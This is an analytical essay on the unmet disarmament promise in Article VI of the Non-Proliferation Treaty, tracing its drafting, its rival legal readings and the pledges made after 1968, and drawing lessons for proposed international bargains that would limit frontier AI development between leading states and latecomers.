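# The nuclear powers' unmet disarmament promise and what it suggests about AI bargains

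## The nuclear bargain and the AI bargains compared with it

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, and five states that already had them agreed to negotiate disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a press account of the parties' latest conference. Many of those parties hold that the five have not kept their side of the agreement.

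The treaty also serves as a model for people who want international limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A few states and companies, the AI incumbents, already lead in frontier AI. Under international limits, the other states, the latecomers, would have to agree not to build these systems, or to build them only on conditions. They would want something in return, and much of what the incumbents could offer would be a promise about the future, as disarmament was in 1968.

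### Two classes of member

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that this prospect drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership against the spread of the bomb. Negotiations began in earnest in Geneva in 1965.

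Article IX of the resulting treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (in the place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and no later test can change its status. France and China stayed out of the treaty for more than two decades before joining in 1992.

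Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and four of them are not on the treaty's list. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of how states leave treaties, Finke (2026) notes that many parties do not recognise the 2003 withdrawal and that the United States regards North Korea as in breach.

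Many non-nuclear-weapon states press for disarmament together through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that stood outside the two Cold War blocs.

### The exchange, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has a preamble and eleven articles. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states make the large concession, promising not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states gave up little in Article I, since a state with the bomb seldom wants its neighbours to have it.

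To verify that concession, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards. These are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, meant to keep it out of weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Robichaud explains that a state under a basic agreement declares its materials and facilities, and the agency inspects what it has declared. This left gaps, and in the 1990s the IAEA found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. A stricter set of rules, the Additional Protocol, followed, but it applies only to the 140 or so states that have accepted it.

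Two articles cover civilian benefits. Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and know-how, with particular regard to developing regions. Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states were to supply peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers of the 1960s hoped to use for large excavations, cheaply and without charging for research and development.

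The disarmament promise is in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every party, not only the five nuclear powers, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. Governments disagree about whether this obliges the five to disarm or only to negotiate.

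The treaty's remaining procedural provisions cover review, amendment and withdrawal. Article VIII required a conference five years after the treaty took effect, to check that the parties were carrying it out, and allows further conferences every five years if a majority wants them. These conferences are now held regularly and work by consensus. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's governing board. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment that would add a disarmament deadline to Article VI.

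Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It also gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear-weapon states still have review conferences and the right to leave, but they no longer have a scheduled decision on renewing the treaty.

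### A promise to act later

The treaty sets deadlines for the non-nuclear-weapon states but none for disarmament. A non-nuclear-weapon state is bound by its renunciation from the day the treaty enters into force for it. The original parties had to start negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days, and each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations, so inspectors had a legal basis for their work in about two years. Article VI, which Robichaud describes as "a mandate with no timeline", calls for an early end to the arms race but sets no date, specifies no number of warheads to dismantle, and gives no body the job of checking.

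An everyday example shows why such an arrangement creates doubt. A village baker learns that a neighbour has bought an oven and plans to open a second bakery. He asks her to sell the oven and stay out of the trade, and promises in return to make her a partner in his shop when business allows. She sells it, and he can see that she has. His promise has no date, he alone judges when business allows, and no court would enforce a promise so vague. With the oven gone, he also has less reason to share his profits than when he made the offer.

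The baker has made a deferred promise, in which the stronger party promises to act later in return for something the weaker party gives up now. The neighbour faces a commitment problem, a situation in which people doubt a promise because the person making it will later have reason to break it and nobody can force them to keep it. Even if the baker is sincere when he makes the promise, the neighbour would be right to worry about what he will want in five years.

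The NPT fits this pattern closely but not perfectly. The neighbour can buy another oven, and a state can likewise withdraw from the treaty under Article X, although it would face heavy pressure. Most states also may not have given up the bomb in exchange for disarmament. Robichaud himself argues that the great majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building it, helped by alliances, export controls and the threat of sanctions. A state that never much wanted the bomb loses less when the promised disarmament doesn't happen.

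Others put reciprocity at the centre. In *A Broken Bargain* (2026), a commentary for the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, Alexis Cudey argues that the treaty's legitimacy depends on the expectation that when one group of states makes concessions, the other will match them with measurable progress. In his view, when that expectation fails, the treaty keeps its legal force but loses political standing. What we can learn from the unmet disarmament promise depends on how important it was in 1968 and how important it is now.

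### Three promises an AI bargain might contain

An incumbent that wanted latecomers to accept limits now could promise that it would later lift those limits, share the technology or the income from it, or restrain its own development. Published proposals contain versions of each.

Of the possible promises, Finke most directly examines lifting the limits. He assumes an agreement that caps compute, the amount of computing power a developer may spend on training an AI system. He calls any condition that triggers a rise in the cap a "relaxation condition". Examples might include solving certain safety problems, a verdict by an expert council, or the passing of a fixed number of years. Finke reviewed eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the NPT, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty because it had done its work. Their exit clauses mostly deal with states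 that want to leave early. A treaty drafter who wanted to promise latecomers that limits will lapse once AI is safe would therefore find no precedent in these agreements.

Finke's relaxation would apply to every signatory at once, including the leaders, so it is not a special promise to latecomers. His account of enforcement still matters to latecomers. He assumes a pessimistic case in which no signatory can switch off another's chips, and the great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that this motive is strongest where states with advanced AI still gain from trade with states that lack it, and he is not sure that they would still gain from it.

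The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in Belfield (2025), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closer to a promise made by one group of states to another. Under the agreement, which is modelled on the NPT, the countries that make the most advanced AI chips would sell them only to states whose safety rules an international agency had certified. A state refused chips would not necessarily be shut out for good, because the members "can reassess" once it complies, but that wording leaves the decision to them. Chips also become outdated within months or a few years, so a state would fall further behind while it waited. Belfield concedes that critics may attack his agreement as they attack the NPT, for drawing an unfair line between those who may have a dangerous capability and those who may not. He does not mention Article VI in this connection, and the likeness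 between its open-ended promise and his reassessment is an inference from the two texts.

Stricter proposals would need the latecomers' consent even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against AI that would far exceed human abilities, and it takes Article I of the NPT as a precedent. It credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but regards the four additional nuclear states as a failure rate that would be unacceptable for superintelligence, because it considers a single breakout anywhere a catastrophe. A regime that can tolerate no holdouts has more reason to offer them something, but the draft relies heavily on denying access and on protective action against states that stay out.

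The second promise, benefit sharing, would give latecomers access to AI systems, computing power, know-how or income. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists it as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of AI to join. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name and design from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which the United States spread civilian nuclear technology. He told Lawfare that his proposal rests on safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation. Under non-proliferation, members would together withhold chips and other key inputs from states that stay outside. Hatz also describes an "NPT+" that would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules for its use and a scheme for sharing its benefits. She notes the objection that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen the world's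 existing hierarchy, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear regime. The NPT clause closest to benefit sharing is Article IV. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes controls on AI chips, interprets the treaty as exchanging restrictions on weapons for access to peaceful technology.

Nobody has yet offered latecomers the third promise, later restraint by the incumbents themselves, as part of a bargain. Such a promise could build on a 2026 statement in which staff and leaders of the main AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the technical and political means to slow the automation of AI research. According to The Decoder, they wanted to be able to slow down if the need arose, but did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026), covering the same appeal, reported that some experts favour a deal akin to nuclear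 arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. No one in these accounts cites Article VI, but the statement fairly plainly resembles it. By joining the NPT, the five nuclear powers undertook to negotiate about disarming, while the signatories asked for the means to slow down. The five could negotiate, and the signatories could get what they asked for, without anyone giving up a warhead or a training run.

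### The ICT4Peace proposal

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, explicitly compares the nuclear bargain with an AI bargain. It proposes an international system in three layers. The first is a narrow binding agreement on extreme risks, namely loss of human control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The agreement would cover only systems that were trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. The second layer is voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared testing methods and incident reports. The third leaves everything else to national governments.

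Unlike the NPT, Stauffacher's binding layer would apply to systems according to what they can do, whoever built them. American, Chinese and European developers would come under the same rule from the start, and no group of states would have special permission because it got there first. He still expects most countries to refuse unless the deal also gives them access to the technology, because otherwise the leaders would seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He proposes help with adapting open models to local languages and needs, regional pools of computing power, and public funding for open models that any country can use.

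Critics who use the ladder image accuse states of building a technology without restriction and then backing rules that stop others from following them. Whatever the safety case for such rules, they lock in the ranking of states at the time of signing, much as the NPT did with its cutoff date of 1 January 1967.

Stauffacher takes Article IV of the NPT, under which states accepted obligations in return for peaceful technology, as a model for AI. He also takes it as a warning, because much of the Global South regards that promise as under-delivered. He reports this judgement without evidence, and others contest it. He concludes that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early, rather than a promissory note".

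He does not extend the warning to Article VI, and few writers on AI do. Hatz sorts her 43 works into four problem areas, none of which is disarmament. Yet two of the three AI promises look more like Article VI than Article IV. An incumbent can share a good deal of technology and stay ahead, but it puts its lead at risk if it lifts the limits on latecomers. If it restrains itself, it gives up some of that lead directly, which is closer to what disarmament required of the five nuclear powers. So the question is whether a state asked to accept limits on AI today, in return for an incumbent's promise to act later, should expect that promise to go unmet, as Article VI has.

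## Two readings of what Article VI requires

Whether the five nuclear-weapon states have broken their promise depends on what they promised. If Article VI obliges them to disarm, they have plainly failed, since they have kept nuclear weapons for more than half a century. If it obliges them only to negotiate, a critic has the harder task of showing that they refused to negotiate or negotiated with no intention of reaching an agreement.

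### The wording

Article VI requires "Each of the Parties" to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on "effective measures" relating to the arms race and nuclear disarmament, and on a general disarmament treaty. The drafters could have limited this duty to the nuclear powers, as they did in Article I, which begins "Each nuclear-weapon State Party". To pursue negotiations is to seek them and carry them on, not necessarily to reach an agreement. "In good faith" limits how a state may behave while it negotiates. In a 1969 judgment about the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held that states with a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful, which a state fails to do if it insists on its own position without considering any change to it. A state can therefore breach a duty to negotiate even if it never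 owed anyone an agreement.

In Article VI, "at an early date" directly follows the reference to the arms race, so on a natural reading it applies to ending that race and sets no date for nuclear disarmament. General and complete disarmament, a standing aim of diplomacy in the 1950s and 1960s, meant that all countries would eliminate weapons of mass destruction and cut conventional forces. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), a collection of declassified US documents from the National Security Archive in Washington, reports that American and Soviet policymakers both thought general and complete disarmament practically impossible to negotiate. If nuclear disarmament had to wait for general disarmament, it would be postponed indefinitely, so it matters whether Article VI links the two.

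### From a call for balance to an article

In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution that envisaged a simple exchange, in which nuclear-armed states would not pass on their weapons and other states would not acquire any. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by a diplomat in the Egyptian delegation at the talks, dates the first American draft to August 1965 and the first Soviet one to September. That autumn the Assembly laid down principles for the treaty, including one that Shaker quotes, "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

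In Geneva, governments disagreed about what would count as balance. They were negotiating in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired and which included eight non-aligned states. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), a Chatham House study of the negotiations, reports that India and Sweden were among those that proposed a package. Non-nuclear states would renounce the bomb, and the nuclear powers would agree to ban nuclear tests, stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, and reduce the American and Soviet arsenals. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union replied that a treaty with such conditions could not be negotiated. In a parallel argument over security guarantees, Shaker reports, the nuclear powers and some of their allies maintained that the treaty itself provided real security, which implied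 that renouncing the bomb was no sacrifice.

Many US allies disagreed. A State Department planning paper of April 1967, which Burr reproduces, described a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told American officials in May that the treaty should lead to disarmament "rather than just a weapons freeze". When Miki raised the matter again in September, the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, declined to offer a legally binding guarantee. The identical drafts that the two superpowers had submitted on 24 August mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, the introductory part that sets out a treaty's aims.

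Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed on 19 September 1967 to move disarmament into the body of the treaty. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), he thought that demanding specific disarmament measures in the near future was "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. He argued that the nuclear powers could not undertake to conclude agreements among themselves, but could undertake to try. He conceded that this "would be an imperfect obligation", because no sanctions would back it, but claimed that it would still be "more than a statement of intention". It would solemnly recognise, in his view, the nuclear powers' special responsibility to reduce and possibly eliminate their weapons. Later in the meeting the American delegate, Adrian Fisher, explained his government's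 decision, announced the day before, to build a limited defence against ballistic missiles. An American cable in Burr's collection reports that non-aligned delegates concluded that the nuclear powers "would simply go on arming themselves".

The two superpowers then rewrote the Mexican text together, and Burr's documents show their reasons. The American delegation wanted to drop the words "all speed" because review conferences might use them to charge the nuclear powers with failing to meet their obligations. Fisher also objected to any promise to abolish nuclear weapons ahead of general disarmament. Burr thinks he meant that the West needed the weapons as long as Soviet conventional forces outmatched NATO's. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, was more relaxed and said that "we will be negotiating here for many years", so the treaty might as well acknowledge it.

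The phrase "effective measures" came out of a dispute about verification. Washington wanted the article to mention verification, but Moscow thought the word might arouse suspicion among the non-nuclear states the article was meant to win over. In October the State Department accepted "effective measures" instead. A Soviet delegate had meanwhile suggested deleting "nuclear" from "nuclear disarmament", since the Americans would not endorse that goal except as part of general disarmament.

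On 8 February 1968, Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared the result with the Mexican proposal and judged the nuclear powers' obligations "considerably weaker". The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968) also shows how far she had moved from the package deal. She accepted that states could hardly bind themselves in law to reach agreements, and that a list of measures might be counterproductive. For Article VI she asked only that the words "at an early date" be added and "nuclear" be restored. The State Department, pleased at her "moderation and reasonableness", wanted to accept both changes. Moscow agreed on 10 March, a day before the superpowers submitted their joint draft.

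| | Mexican proposal, September 1967 | Superpowers' draft, January 1968 | Final text, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Each nuclear-weapon state | Every party | Every party |
| The duty | Negotiate in good faith "to arrive at further agreements" | Negotiate in good faith | Negotiate in good faith |
| Pace | "With all speed and perseverance" | None stated | "At an early date", for ending the arms race |
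| Subjects | A test ban; an end to manufacture; liquidation of stockpiles; removal of weapons from arsenals; general and complete disarmament | Effective measures on the arms race and disarmament; general and complete disarmament | Effective measures on the arms race and nuclear disarmament; general and complete disarmament |

Castañeda used the phrase "imperfect obligation" to describe his own draft, which bound the nuclear powers by name and committed them to aim for the agreements it listed, but writers often apply it to Article VI as adopted. The final text is weaker on every line of the table. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, calls it a "watered down" response to the demand for a disarmament commitment.

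Mexico had reason to settle for it, because it wanted the treaty to succeed. In April 1968 its president instructed the Mexican delegation to seek changes that would increase support for the treaty and to mediate among Latin American governments that disagreed about it, according to the Wilson Center's page for *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968). India, which had insisted to the end on linking the treaty to disarmament and was already moving towards a bomb, refused to sign.

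The non-nuclear states also won some means of pressing the five later, including regular review conferences and a 25-year first term. Harries quotes British officials who, preparing to persuade West Germany, wrote that a review would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Italy's ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset". Harries interprets the limited term as a way of making the sacrifice look conditional, an effect that ended with the 1995 extension. In February 1968, Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found the results unsatisfactory. She suggested that parties might treat a blatant disregard of the disarmament aims as an extraordinary event that permits withdrawal. Harries reports that Sweden's effort to make this explicit failed.

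### A duty to negotiate

Christopher Ford published the fullest legal defence of the nuclear powers' position in 2007, while he was the United States' Special Representative for Nuclear Nonproliferation. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007), he argues that the article requires all states to pursue negotiations in good faith but requires no particular disarmament step. The drafters chose the word "pursue", which he takes to mean seeking to engage in negotiations, as distinct from concluding them, which means bringing them to a successful end.

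The drafting record gives him a good deal of support. Non-aligned states repeatedly asked for specific measures. Ford's notes list Egypt's proposal, seconded by Burma, for an article obliging the nuclear powers to halt the arms race and to reduce and eliminate their stocks. They also list later efforts by West Germany and Spain to insert more detail. All of these failed. Canada, a non-nuclear state, agreed with the superpowers that linking the treaty to disarmament agreements would postpone it indefinitely. Governments that signed in 1968 could see that the text lacked these measures. On this argument, reading a duty to disarm into the treaty now would give the non-nuclear states a term that they tried and failed to obtain.

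Negotiation also takes at least two willing sides. The United States cannot conclude a disarmament treaty with Russia if Russia refuses, and it would be odd if one state's refusal put another in breach of its obligations. Castañeda conceded this when he said that the nuclear powers could promise to try but not to agree.

Another part of the defence concerns security conditions. In the preamble, "the easing of international tension and the strengthening of trust between States" are to "facilitate" an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stockpiles, under a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The Arms Control Association article *Disarmament* describes a shared expectation in 1968 that progress would come as international security conditions permitted. American officials later based policy on this idea. Gibbons notes that the US initiative Creating an Environment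 for Nuclear Disarmament rested on the assumption that disarmament can be achieved only once the international environment is more benign.

Defenders of this reading add that Article VI binds every party, so the other parties share the work. Scheinman (2020), in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, describes the view that the treaty's title shows disarmament to be a supporting element. Article VI is also far less precise than the non-proliferation articles, and Scheinman reports that people who hold this view do not attribute the difference to careless drafting. Ford even calls the US record of compliance excellent. That judgement rests on both his reading of the law and his account of American policy, and a reader can accept the first but doubt the second.

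### A duty to finish negotiating

The ICJ supported the rival reading in an advisory opinion of 8 July 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked the court in December 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges divided sharply on that question, but in a paragraph on disarmament they agreed unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. The court reasoned that Article VI goes beyond a duty of conduct and requires states to achieve a precise result, nuclear disarmament, by negotiating in good faith. Judges from all five nuclear-weapon states sat on the court at the time. Although judges do not represent their governments, these votes make it hard to dismiss the paragraph as the work of one political camp.

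Advisory opinions are not binding. Ford calls this part of the opinion legally ill-founded and stresses that the court does not make international law and cannot add to Article VI what its drafters left out. The General Assembly had not asked about disarmament either. Stephen Schwebel, the court's American vice-president, voted for the paragraph but complained in his separate text that if it covered only the treaty's parties, it stated the obvious, and if it covered anyone else, nobody had argued the point before the court. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, suggested instead that a duty both to negotiate disarmament and to achieve it might now be owed to all states.

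Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, defends a demanding reading on different grounds in his 2011 book on interpreting the treaty. He treats non-proliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament as aims of equal standing in one contract, so the nuclear-weapon states cannot strictly enforce non-proliferation while treating disarmament as a hope. He examined their policies from 1998 to 2008 and found that they had largely done this. One of his critics is a former official who was responsible for US policy on the treaty from 1998 to 2002. In a review for the Arms Control Association, this official agreed that much of the Bush administration's policy was wrong but saw the disagreement as about policy, not legal interpretation.

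Joyner's side can answer the drafting record with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement whose rules lawyers also apply to older treaties. Under the convention, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The negotiating record is a supplementary aid that can confirm a meaning or help when the text is ambiguous or absurd. The American cables that Burr published carry even less weight, because they show what one government privately wanted, and other governments could not have agreed to a meaning they had never seen.

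The deal as a whole also gives a reason to read Article VI as requiring disarmament itself. If a state could satisfy Article VI by negotiating forever, the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states could be permanent without anyone breaking the treaty. Yet both nuclear and non-nuclear governments told the Geneva committee that the treaty was "not an end in itself", and Harries sees Article VI's main political contribution as the message that the inequality was temporary. Fred Mulley, the British minister, warned the committee that the treaty would not last without some progress on disarmament. A reading under which the promise could never be broken fits badly with those assurances. Scheinman reports that most of the treaty's non-nuclear states hold that the five nuclear states must achieve disarmament as well as pursue it.

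### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to turn the court's opinion into a binding judgment by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the ICJ. It claimed that they had failed to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had done so in general terms, and the other six did not consent, so three cases went ahead.

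The Marshall Islands based its case against the United Kingdom on Article VI. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them relied on customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. The Marshall Islands argued that the duty to negotiate disarmament had become such a rule.

On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without considering whether anyone had breached a duty to disarm. It found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its applications, because a dispute requires that each respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its position. The Marshall Islands had declared at a conference in Mexico in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal obligations. The majority thought this too general because it did not say what each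 state had done wrong. The votes were nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case the judges divided eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

Several dissenting judges thought the test too formal, since the Marshall Islands could have stated its complaint in a letter and filed again. In 2017, however, the United Kingdom stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent. A separate suit by the Marshall Islands against the United States failed the same year, when an American appeals court held that judges could not enforce Article VI.

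### What the text and the record settle

Ford is right on several points. Article VI sets no date for nuclear disarmament and requires no particular measure. The non-nuclear states had asked for both urgency and detail, but they signed a text with only a little urgency and no detail. They also accepted that their renunciation of nuclear weapons would not depend on the five nuclear powers taking specific steps. The failure to conclude a test ban, for instance, therefore does not automatically release a non-nuclear state from Article II.

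The record contains little support for the 1996 opinion's phrase "bring to a conclusion." Castañeda and Myrdal both wanted a stronger article, but each said that a promise to reach agreement was not legally feasible. The opinion is easier to defend if it means that states must negotiate with the aim of finishing. Castañeda's draft stated that aim, and the final wording arguably implies it, because a state that has decided never to give up its weapons cannot negotiate in good faith about giving them up.

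The record also counts against reading Article VI as only an aspiration. Its proposer moved disarmament out of the preamble because he wanted a legal obligation. The American delegation struck out "all speed" because it feared that other states would hold the nuclear powers to the phrase, and it would not have worried about a phrase with no legal weight. The argument that Article VI binds every party is correct, but it does little to excuse the nuclear powers, because a state like Sweden can take part in talks on general disarmament but has no warheads to give up.

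The better reading of Article VI is that it does not allow nuclear disarmament to wait for general disarmament, though this is less certain. Castañeda objected that the preamble made each nuclear measure depend on a general disarmament treaty, and he worded his article to avoid this. The superpowers blurred the distinction by dropping the word "nuclear", but restored it at Myrdal's request. Article VI now treats nuclear disarmament and the general treaty as separate subjects of negotiation. The preamble still links them, however, and defenders of the five nuclear powers can cite it to argue that nuclear disarmament may wait.

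The treaty does not settle how far bad relations between the great powers excuse inaction. Article VI contains no exception for security conditions, and the preamble presents the easing of tension as a help to disarmament, not a precondition for it. Hostility may explain why talks failed, but it is a poorer explanation for never proposing any, since arms control is largely meant for states that distrust each other. The drafters did not specify how long a state may go without negotiating before its good faith is in doubt, and the International Court of Justice did not settle that question in its 2016 judgments.

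## What the nuclear powers pledged after 1968 and what they did

For the treaty's first 25 years, the non-nuclear-weapon states could press for disarmament at review conferences, with a decision on renewing the treaty still to come. The arsenals still grew. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, a report by an American task force on proliferation, puts the world total at some 36,000 warheads in 1964. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986. The total was falling fast by 1995, when the treaty's first term ended.

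### The 1995 extension

The parties met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995 to decide the treaty's future, and 175 of the 178 took part, according to the Acronym Institute (1995), a British disarmament group. Article X allowed a majority of the parties to decide for all of them. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, describes the conference in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He recalls that almost every party wanted the treaty to continue, but they disagreed about how long and on what terms.

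Canada proposed extending the treaty indefinitely without conditions. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states wanted a series of 25-year terms, each following automatically unless a majority voted against it. Mexico proposed an indefinite extension with a list of disarmament goals attached. The United Nations (1995) record of the debate lists 103 states behind Canada's text at the start and eight more later, for a total of 111, which was more than the 90 needed to win a vote.

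Under Indonesia's plan, the parties could first have voted to end the treaty in 2020, and the nuclear powers would have gone into every review conference before then with that vote in mind. Indefinite extension ruled out the vote, so the non-nuclear states could no longer act together by refusing to renew the treaty.

Dhanapala writes that many non-nuclear states feared losing "leverage" over the nuclear powers. Their leverage was limited, because most of them depended on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building bombs and would have been hurt if it lapsed. They were also divided. A meeting of the Non-Aligned Movement in Bandung, Indonesia, in late April ended without a common position because South Africa and Benin, among others, favoured indefinite extension. The non-aligned states had asked for a secret ballot to protect their members from outside pressure, while Western and Eastern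 European states wanted an open vote, and the delegates never settled the question.

Canada had the votes, but Dhanapala thought a split decision would weaken the treaty, so he put together a package that the conference could adopt without a vote. The NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) approved three decisions and a resolution on 11 May. One decision strengthened the review process by adding a preparatory meeting of about ten working days in each of the three years before a review conference. Another set out principles and objectives, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996 and immediate talks on a treaty to stop producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. The nuclear-weapon states were also to make "systematic and progressive efforts to reduce nuclear weapons globally". The last decision extended the treaty indefinitely.

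The resolution called on all Middle Eastern states outside the NPT to join it, and on all states in the region to work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Fourteen Arab states had first proposed a text that expressed concern about Israel by name. They declined to sponsor the milder version, so the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom sponsored it. Dhanapala doubts that the conference would otherwise have extended the treaty without a vote.

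He described the extension as legally binding and the decisions on review and objectives as "politically-binding". The extension text mentions the other decisions only in its introductory paragraphs. Its main text says that a majority favours indefinite extension and that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely", so a failure to meet the disarmament goals could not undo the extension. As in 1968, the non-nuclear states met their side of the bargain at once, and the nuclear powers were to meet theirs later. Thomas Graham, a senior American delegate, wrote afterwards that failure to meet the objectives would "endanger the permanent status of the NPT". Dhanapala agreed, but both were predicting a political reaction, since no clause gave the non-nuclear states a remedy.

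The new objectives asked the nuclear-weapon states to show "utmost restraint" until a test ban took effect. But China exploded a nuclear device on 15 May, four days after the decision, and France resumed testing in September. Both countries stopped in 1996 and signed the test ban that year.

### The thirteen steps and the Action Plan

The NPT Review Conference of 2000 reaffirmed the 1995 objectives and agreed on thirteen practical steps for carrying out Article VI. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve governments, quotes the best-known step in its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). In that step, the nuclear-weapon states gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals. This was a promise of a result, so a government that reads Article VI as only a duty to negotiate cannot read its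 2000 commitment the same way. It can still argue that a conference document does not amend a treaty.

Other steps were more specific. The parties wanted the test ban in force early and a fissile-material treaty within five years. They also wanted the United States and Russia to bring into force START II, a 1993 treaty cutting their long-range weapons, and to conclude a START III with deeper cuts. The two countries were to preserve the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against such weapons. The plans for these three treaties collapsed within about two years. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never taken effect. The two countries also abandoned another of the thirteen steps, a scheme for IAEA inspectors to check material from dismantled warheads.

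After a failed conference in 2005, the parties agreed on a 64-point Action Plan in May 2010, a month after the United States and Russia signed a new arms treaty, New START. Twenty-two of the points concern disarmament, and the rest deal with non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. In Action 5, the five nuclear-weapon states committed to speeding up concrete progress, including a smaller role for nuclear weapons in military doctrine, and agreed to report back in 2014. But that progress had to promote international stability and "undiminished and increased security", a phrase a government can cite whenever it thinks cuts would make it less safe.

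| Pledge | Year | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclude a test ban by 1996 and bring it into force | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Concluded on time, but nine necessary ratifications are missing |
| Hold no test explosions in the meantime | 2000, 2010 | All five have complied since 1996; the United States has threatened to resume |
| Negotiate a fissile-material treaty | 1995, 2000, 2010 | No negotiations |
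| Make further US-Russian cuts by treaty | 2000, 2010 | New START took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026 without a successor |
| Reduce nuclear weapons globally | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Total down, usable warheads rising |
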